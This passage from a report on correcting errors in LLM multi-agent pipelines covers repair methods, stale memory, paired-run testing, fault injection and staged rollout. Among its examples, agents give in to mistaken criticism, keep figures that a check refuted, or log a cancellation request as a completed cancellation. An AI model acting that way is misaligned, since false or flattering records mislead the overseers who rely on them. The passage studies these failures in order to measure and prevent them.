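Repeating the last step would not help, because no accommodation on the list is both suitable for the family and cheap enough. Dittany keeps the route and transport, calculates that $2,280 is left for accommodation, and adds a new search. The search finds suitable accommodation for $1,980, which brings the trip's total to $2,700. If a change invalidates an accepted result, Dittany also reassesses the finished steps that used it, so it can catch an outdated budget that Zhai and colleagues' rule would miss.

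Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 30 publicly available multi-agent programs with 300 tasks each. Without it, 3,779 of the 9,000 tasks failed and 5,221 succeeded. With it, 2,838 of the failing tasks succeeded and 431 of the successful ones failed. The recovery rate is therefore *r* = 2,838 / 3,779 = 75.1%, and the disruption rate is *d* = 431 / 5,221 = 8.3%. With a failure rate of *p* = 42.0%, the formula for the change in success gives

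0.420 × 0.751 − 0.580 × 0.083 ≈ 0.315 − 0.048 = 0.267

or 26.7 percentage points, which matches the measured rise from 58.0% to 84.8%. The break-even failure rate is about 10%. Dittany lowered the success rate of four programs, and three of those had been failing on less than 4% of their tasks.

These rates include some chance variation, because Sun and colleagues did not run the unrepaired programs twice. Much of the gain came from supplying something a program had left out. One program for analysing shares usually omitted a required measure of volatility, and 276 of the 279 tasks where this happened succeeded with Dittany. Adding a missing figure that no other agent has used is likely to cause few side effects. The same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran the programs and judged the answers that needed interpretation, so the judging may have missed the same errors the programs made.

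Sun and colleagues also tested four other ways to recover from failures. Reflexion has the system write a critique of its failed attempt and try again. Iterative rollback reruns the system from a saved state just before the failure, then from an earlier one if that rerun fails too. SupervisorAgent adds an agent that watches and guides the others. AgentTether diagnoses what went wrong and guides a rerun.

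| Method | Tasks that succeeded | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.01% | 318 |
| Reflexion | 63.48% | 495 |
| Iterative rollback | 58.21% | 431 |
| SupervisorAgent | 48.39% | 495 |
| AgentTether | 50.41% | 451 |
| Dittany | 84.76% | 375 |

Compared with no repair, rollback completed only about 18 more tasks out of 9,000 and used 36% more tokens. Individual programs changed much more, in both directions. One research program's success rate rose from 50% to 96% with rollback, while a travel program's fell from 87% to 27%. A coding program's fell from 70% to zero with either rollback or Reflexion. A fall to exactly zero looks more like a technical incompatibility than ordinary disruption, though Sun and colleagues don't explain it.

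SupervisorAgent and AgentTether did worse than no repair, but their results on 25 of the 30 programs are not directly comparable with the others because Sun and colleagues used results with different settings and assessments. On the five programs where all methods had the same assessment, SupervisorAgent averaged 52% and AgentTether 62%, compared with 69% for no repair. Five programs are too few to judge either method in general.

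Sun and colleagues tested more directly how far a repair should reach by running Dittany with different repair components. When it could repair only the current step, its success rate was 52.5%, below the 58.0% with no repair. When it could change only the remaining plan, the rate was 69.2%, and using both gave 84.8%. Repairing the current step therefore lowered the success rate by itself but raised it when combined with changes to the plan. This is consistent with the idea that fixing one step often leaves later steps that no longer fit. However, the paper gives only totals for these versions, so the losses might have other causes, such as a step that failed its check and had no other way to continue.

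### Old conclusions in an agent's memory

An agent's memory can keep a conclusion in use long after the task that produced it. If the purchaser concludes from the demand figure that it needs a larger warehouse and stores that conclusion, correcting the figure later does not remove it. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information and 127 with updating it, compared with the 27 that dealt with any kind of rollback.

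Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, adapt truth maintenance to this problem. When a new fact replaces an old one, their system marks the old fact as superseded and follows the recorded links to whatever depended on it. It flags claims based on the old fact for verification and keeps decisions based on those claims only as history. It deletes nothing, because old records may still correctly answer questions about the past. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, for example, restaurant tips should no longer be based on Sydney, but the system still needs that record to answer where the user used to live.

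In a test with 300 questions, the system made 3 mistakes with the step that follows the links and 11 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers supplied the links by hand, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could find them itself.

Many memory systems do not record links. They wait for an old conclusion to produce wrong answers, and they count its successes and failures. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose a correction makes a stored conclusion wrong in 25% of the cases where an agent uses it. If each success adds a point and each failure removes one, 100 uses add 75 points and remove 25. The outdated conclusion gains 50 points, so the system treats it as increasingly reliable.

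Weighting failures more heavily solves this. If a good conclusion fails 5% of the time and an outdated one 25%, Zhou and colleagues calculate that one failure should count about as much as seven successes. Over 100 uses, a good conclusion then gains 95 points and loses 35, while an outdated one gains 75 and loses 175.

Such counters were tested on questions about a collection of facts that was edited during the test. Two counters modelled on existing memory systems left about half of 156 outdated conclusions in use at the end. A counter with suitable weights left 2% in use.

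Notifying the memory of each correction worked better still. The system withdrew the affected conclusions as soon as it was notified, and it gave no outdated answers when every edit was reported. When only half were reported, it gave 325 outdated answers per 10,000 questions. Adding the weighted counter as a backup reduced this to 28, because the failures that follow an unreported correction can still reveal much of the stale work.

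Withdrawing everything that a correction touches can also make a system less accurate. In a test with real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, withdrawing conclusions after every change lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. A typical year's changes affected only about 3% of the answers that a stored conclusion gave, so the system was discarding conclusions that were still nearly always right.

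### What no method can undo

The 27 works on rollback in the survey by Ding and colleagues cover three abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing effects outside the system. The last is the rarest, and it matters most to a company that has already placed an order.

Zhai and colleagues stress that a better model can't remove this limit. Once an agent's bill payment has settled, replanning can't reverse it. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, knowing exactly which later steps relied on the file doesn't restore it. The time agents spent on discarded work can't be recovered either.

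Compensation also has limits that a log may not show. A follow-up email can correct a wrong delivery date, but the customer may already have hired staff for that date. Asking the supplier to take back 200 units works only if the supplier agrees. If an agent records the request as a completed cancellation, it creates the same kind of false record that misled the models in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments.

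A company can change the order of the work and the tools it gives its agents. Zhai and colleagues suggest adding ways to cancel or amend an action, and putting off irreversible steps until late in the task. If the purchaser holds each order for a day while a checker reviews the forecast, a wrong figure leaves the company with a draft to redo instead of 200 unwanted units. However, this delays every order by a day, including the correct ones.

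## How to measure a correction's effects before relying on it

A company can test how a checker's corrections affect its pipeline before letting the checker act on real orders. It saves copies of past runs, corrects one output in each copy, and runs the downstream agents from that point without letting their actions reach suppliers or customers.

### A paired-run test, step by step

1. Choose runs that ended well as well as runs that ended badly.
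2. Save the state at the moment when the correction would arrive. This includes messages, files, databases and each agent's memory.
3. Continue from the saved state several times without the correction.
4. Restore the same state, apply one correction, and continue the same number of times.
5. Compare every downstream output and action between the two sets, along with any file or database that either set changed.

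If the company tests only failed runs, it will never see the harm a valid correction can do, because it can only spoil a run that would have succeeded despite the error. The purchaser that cuts every forecast by one sixth produces runs like this, since its orders come out right even though the forecasts are wrong. To measure the effects of mistaken corrections, the company also needs runs in which the forecast was right and the checker changes it anyway.

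If 95% of runs succeed, a random sample of 50 will contain about two or three failures, too few to estimate the recovery rate *r*. The company can instead sample failures and successes separately, measure *r* on the failures and *d* on the successes, and take the failure rate *p* from its ordinary records.

Step 4 should also copy what the company would do after a late correction. If it would rerun only the purchaser, the test should do the same and leave the old budget in place. Rerunning everything would remove the stale work that the test is meant to find.

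All of this has to happen in a simulation, because otherwise every continuation would send a real order to the supplier. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source program for rerunning agents from a chosen step, but excludes tools with real side effects from its scope. The simulation also has to be accurate. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) repeat every recorded action before each test and check that every result matches the original byte for byte.

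### Repeating the uncorrected run

LLMs can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. Shah explains that computer arithmetic rounds differently depending on the order of operations, and that this order can depend on how many other requests the provider is processing. Some of the newest models have no temperature setting at all. A model running alone on a local computer with a fixed random seed did produce identical outputs.

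A single uncorrected run can't show which differences the correction caused, because a failed run can succeed when restarted even if nothing is changed. Canale and Soulis tested this on 62 failed runs of an agent doing office work for a simulated online shop. When they restarted the runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. When they restarted from an early step, just before the agent's first irreversible action, 3.5% succeeded, partly because they had kept only runs that usually failed again from there. Since the rate of chance recovery can vary by step, the uncorrected continuations should start from the same step as the corrected ones.

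Successes can be lucky too, as the unrepaired reruns of Magentic-One showed, so some "disruptions" would have happened without any correction.

Reusing the outputs from before the change in both sets of runs reduces the noise. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) describes experiments that freeze everything before the changed step, because upstream agents would otherwise write different reports each time. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tests how the wording of a speech affects agents in a game of bluffing and voting. The researchers stored the model's answers up to the first reworded speech, reused them in every version, and generated everything after that speech afresh. They also ran the unchanged version twice for each speaker and day, which shows how much two runs of the same version differ.

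*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that repeating a test averages out random differences but not systematic ones. Suppose the company ran the uncorrected continuations on Monday and the corrected ones on Friday, after the supplier had raised its prices. Every corrected budget would be higher, however many times the company repeated the test.

### What to count

For each saved run and each downstream output, the company can compare how often the output was right with and without the correction. From this it can calculate several measures:

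- The share of outputs changed, counting differences in quantities and decisions but not in wording.
- The share made worse, meaning outputs that were right less often with the correction.
- The farthest agent affected, measured in handoffs from the corrected agent.
- The number of irreversible actions, such as settled payments, that happened only with the correction.
- The share left stale, meaning outputs that should have changed but didn't.

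The first three need an adjustment for chance. If 9% of outputs get worse with the correction, but 6% also get worse by chance when the company compares two sets of uncorrected continuations, only about 3% is due to the correction. An average over all outputs is not enough, because a correction that improves half of them and damages the other half would appear to have no effect.

A few continuations give little evidence of a correction's effect on any single run. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, a model proposed changing a customer's refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent failed in all five continuations with the change and succeeded in three of five with its original refund. If the change had made no difference, all three successes would still fall on the uncorrected side about one time in twelve. Using fifty saved runs, each with five continuations with the correction and five without,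 gives a much more reliable average, but it requires 500 continuations, or 1,500 agent calls if three agents work downstream.

The comparison should cover more than the recorded graph. A test that checks only the order, the budget and the report would miss the warehouse agent and its shared spreadsheet. Canale and Soulis compare the final state of the whole shop with what the task required, including refunds to the cent, stock in each warehouse and emails sent. This catches damage by any route if it leaves a trace in the simulated world, but not a wrong conclusion that an agent stores in memory and first uses a week later.

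### Benchmarks that include unnecessary corrections

Canale and Soulis's benchmark comes closest to a ready-made test of this kind. In one part, a model reads a failed run and replaces one action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points.

In another part of the study, five models watched 87 runs in progress, without knowing that 62 would fail and 25 would succeed. Each model could replace one action per run. On the successful runs, the models intervened in 17 of 125 opportunities, and on average these interventions did no measurable harm. This is encouraging, but the researchers had kept only successful runs that still succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted, which excluded the runs that would be easiest to disrupt. Each run also had only one agent, so the test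 could not measure effects on downstream agents.

The same experiment shows why a company should test a checker under the conditions it will work in. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it saw the finished run and knew the run had failed, but only 30.6 on the same runs when it had to decide while they were in progress. It often stepped in early and made the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake.

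Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested both valid and mistaken criticism. Let *f* be the share of correct items that an agent breaks after mistaken criticism, and *s* the share of faulty items that it fixes after valid criticism. Bui combines them into

balanced accuracy = ((1 − *f*) + *s*) / 2

An agent that ignores all criticism (*f* = 0, *s* = 0) scores 0.5, as does one that always gives in, breaking every correct item and fixing every faulty one. This matters because telling agents to be stubborn reduced false reversals only by making them reject valid hints as well. Having the agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it read the criticism worked better. On a set of very hard academic questions, this cut false reversals from 70.2% to 14.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but only from 7.5% to 6.2% for Gemini 4.0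 Argon, which rarely gave in anyway.

Neither *f* nor *s* includes cases where valid criticism of one item leads the agent to break another. The balanced score also gives the two rates equal weight, as if valid and mistaken corrections were equally common. If only one correction in 20 is mistaken, a company should weight the rates to reflect that and the harm each kind of failure does.

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) applies a similar pair of scores to messages between agents. In 840 cases where either the sender or the receiver was right, but not both, it measures whether wrong receivers improve and right ones keep their answers. These are ordinary messages rather than corrections from outside, and the scores cover only the receiver. No benchmark covered here makes both right and wrong corrections in a pipeline and scores every agent downstream, so a company that wants those figures has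 to build its own test.

### How much a 50-task pilot can establish

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without interventions to estimate *p*, *r* and *d*, then deploying the interventions only if *p* exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. A pilot this size can reveal severe harm like MiniMax's but can't rule out moderate harm.

Suppose 28 of 50 tasks succeed without corrections and all 28 still succeed with them. The estimated disruption rate is zero. But if the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no disruptions in 28 tasks would be 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. In general, the 95% upper bound after *n* successful tasks without a disruption is

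*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n*. To rule out a disruption rate above 5%, the company needs 59 successful tasks with no disruptions. To rule out one above 1%, it needs 299. Running the same 28 tasks again won't do, because it gives a better estimate for those tasks but no information about kinds of task that the sample left out.

The recovery rate is uncertain too. If corrections rescue 4 of the other 22 tasks, the estimated gain from the pilot is 8 percentage points. But a true recovery rate of only 6.5% would still produce 4 or more rescues about 5% of the time. With that rate and a disruption rate of 10%, the corrections would lower the success rate by nearly 3 percentage points. It's unlikely that both rates are that unfavourable, but the pilot results don't rule it out.

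The pilot that Vasudev and colleagues ran on household tasks had a similar weakness. If its 56% disruption rate comes from 9 of 16 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. With their recovery rate of 12%, the break-even failure rate would then be between 71% and 87%, still below the measured failure rate of 89%. But the recovery rate could be as low as about 7.5%, which with a disruption rate of 80% would raise the break-even point to 91%. The full test went in the predicted direction, but the pilot had not ruled out the opposite result.

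A pilot's results also apply only to the kind of work it covered. Vasudev and colleagues checked their predictions on new tasks of the same type, and they expect a pilot on factual questions to be a poor guide to coding. A high failure rate is also not enough to justify intervening. In one check on a different kind of work, Qwen wrote each software fix in a single attempt and failed 90% of the time, but interventions did not help because the agent had no earlier progress to build on and the warning gave it no new information.

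Using rates from another study is no safer. None of Vasudev and colleagues' methods raised GLM-4.7's success rate on either HotPotQA or GAIA, even though their pooled counts for the model on those benchmarks, 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, would suggest a clear gain.

### Predicting how far a change travels

REPA, the method in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measures how strongly each agent responds to a changed input and combines the responses along the graph, because testing every possible correction to every agent would take a long time.

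The researchers ran the same task twice, once with an error inserted. An LLM then scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs, from 0 to 1, for each of four kinds of error. From many such pairs, they estimated how much of an upstream change gets into an agent's input and how much of that the agent passes on. Multiplying the two gives a strength for each arrow in the graph. To predict the change at the end of the pipeline, REPA multiplies the strengths along each route and adds the routes together:

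final change = initial change × (sum over all routes of the product of the strengths)

Suppose the purchaser passes on 0.8 of a change in the forecast, and the writer passes on 0.5 of a change in the order. The writer also reads the forecast directly, with a strength of 0.3. The report then receives

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.7

of the original change, so a change of 0.5 in the forecast becomes 0.35 in the report. If nobody had recorded the direct link, the prediction would be only 0.2. The full method replaces each strength with a four-by-four grid of numbers, because one kind of error upstream can cause another kind downstream.

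In tests on six workflows with three Qwen models, REPA predicted which conditions would produce the largest final changes. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured order, where 1 is a perfect match. A direct method, which ignored the graph and predicted the final change from the initial one, reached 0.47. REPA was much worse at predicting the size of a change. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct method. In a test on questions about photosynthesis, it ranked the conditions well (0.82), but its size predictions were off by 0.39 on average. A company could therefore use REPA to decide which agents to test first, but not to replace the tests.

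REPA predicts how large a change will be, not whether it is an improvement, so a correction that fixes the whole report could get the same score as one that ruins it. The researchers fitted it to inserted errors, and agents may respond differently to corrections. For example, Singh and Pawar's analyst kept figures that a check had refuted. A company could refit the strengths using corrected inputs. In the researchers' check, about 100 measurements per agent were enough for fairly stable estimates.

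REPA would still be limited because it doesn't allow negative strengths, so changes that arrive by two routes always add up. Suppose the report gives only the difference between the forecast and the order. If a correction lowers both by 200 units, the difference stays the same, but REPA would predict a large change. It would also miss the opposite case, in which two errors used to cancel and a correction removes one of them.

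### Trying a fix at each step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step that caused a failure by trying to repair each step. An LLM writes three slightly edited replacements for a step, and the system works through the later steps again with each one. If any replacement turns the failure into a success, the system counts the step as responsible and keeps the smallest edit that worked.

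Across four benchmarks, this repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. Bonagiri and colleagues put the cost at about $0.05 to $0.15 per successful repair. Dividing each benchmark's total bill, including the original runs, by its number of successful repairs gives a wider range, from $0.05 for programming problems to $0.51 for difficult questions that required web searches, where only 32 repairs succeeded. On school mathematics problems, recording the steps in enough detail to rerun them was associated with a drop in the agent's initial accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, which the repairs then made up.

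The repair rate probably overstates what a company could expect. On three of the benchmarks, an LLM predicted the outcome of the repaired run, which was never executed. The model that wrote the repairs could also see the right answer, although it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of its repairs fell by 21 percentage points on the web-search questions and 6 on medical ones, but not on mathematics or programming. A run counted as repaired if one of three attempts succeeded, and no one reran the unrepaired step to see how many runs would have recovered anyway.

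Bonagiri and colleagues repaired only failed runs, so their method gives no disruption rate. A company could instead apply each correction to successful runs, rerun the later steps, and record which steps most often cause a failure when corrected.

*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) also corrects one agent at a time in failed tasks, but reduces the number of agent calls by reusing the saved outputs of every agent upstream. Testing each agent in a chain of four once takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 agent calls this way, compared with 16 for four complete reruns.

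### Planting faults on purpose

A company with few recorded errors to correct can create some through fault injection, which means deliberately causing failures and watching the effects. Doing this in a live system is called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in Netflix's live systems to check that the systems could handle them.

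Several tools now do this for LLM agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists one that alters the responses coming back from the model, and others that interfere with tools and with messages between agents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents 275 recorded runs covering ten types of fault in five multi-agent systems, along with matching runs without the fault. These projects study faults and how to find them. To study corrections, a tester has to plant a fault, let it spread, and then fix it:

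| Run | Forecast at the handoff | Forecast after the budget is written |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uncorrected error | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Right correction | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Mistaken correction | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Comparing the run with the right correction to the run with the uncorrected error shows the correction's effect. Comparing it to the clean run shows how much damage remains after the correction. The harm from a false alarm is the difference between the run with a mistaken correction and the clean run. Software for making these comparisons is incomplete. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records matching runs with and without a fault, but users still have to compare them by hand.

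Nobody downstream has adapted to a planted error, as they may have to a natural one. If the forecaster is normally accurate and a tester plants a single forecast of 1,200, the purchaser has no habit of cutting forecasts, so the correction looks harmless. Testers therefore also need to use real errors from the company's records.

Live tests are useful because simulations leave out much of what surrounds the pipeline. Microsoft's test of its storage repair, for example, did not reveal the surge of resumed requests. A live test could reveal this kind of overload, but it exposes real customers to the damage. It should therefore start with a few products, use orders that the supplier knows are tests, and have a switch that stops every agent involved.

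### Starting with a small share of the work

Software companies often make a staged or canary release, in which a change goes to a small part of their traffic first and is widened only if nothing goes wrong. A company could test corrections the same way. The checker would examine every task but apply its corrections in only a random 5% of them, and in the rest it would record what it would have changed. The company could then compare tasks the checker corrected with tasks it would have corrected. Comparing all tasks would dilute the effect, since most need no correction.

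Small effects take a long time to detect. Suppose 95% of flagged tasks succeed without a correction and 93% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the company needs about 1,300 corrected tasks and 19 times as many uncorrected ones. If the checker flags 1,000 tasks a day and corrects 5% of them, collecting them takes nearly four weeks. An event that happens once in 10,000 corrections, such as a duplicate payment, would probably not occur in that time, so the company still needs safeguards for irreversible actions.

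Shared memory can distort the comparison. If a corrected task stores the new forecast where other tasks can read it, the uncorrected tasks change too, and the measured difference shrinks. Assigning each customer or product line entirely to one group reduces this problem if their records are separate. Google's regions lacked this separation in June 2025, when data they shared triggered an outage.

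A small release also creates a small load. In the earlier exchange-rate example, correcting 5% of the products takes 75 LLM calls instead of 1,500, which the provider can handle in four minutes with its spare capacity. The full release could still cause an overload, so the company should widen the release in steps, watch for queues and retries at each step, and limit how many reruns can start per minute even after the early steps go well.
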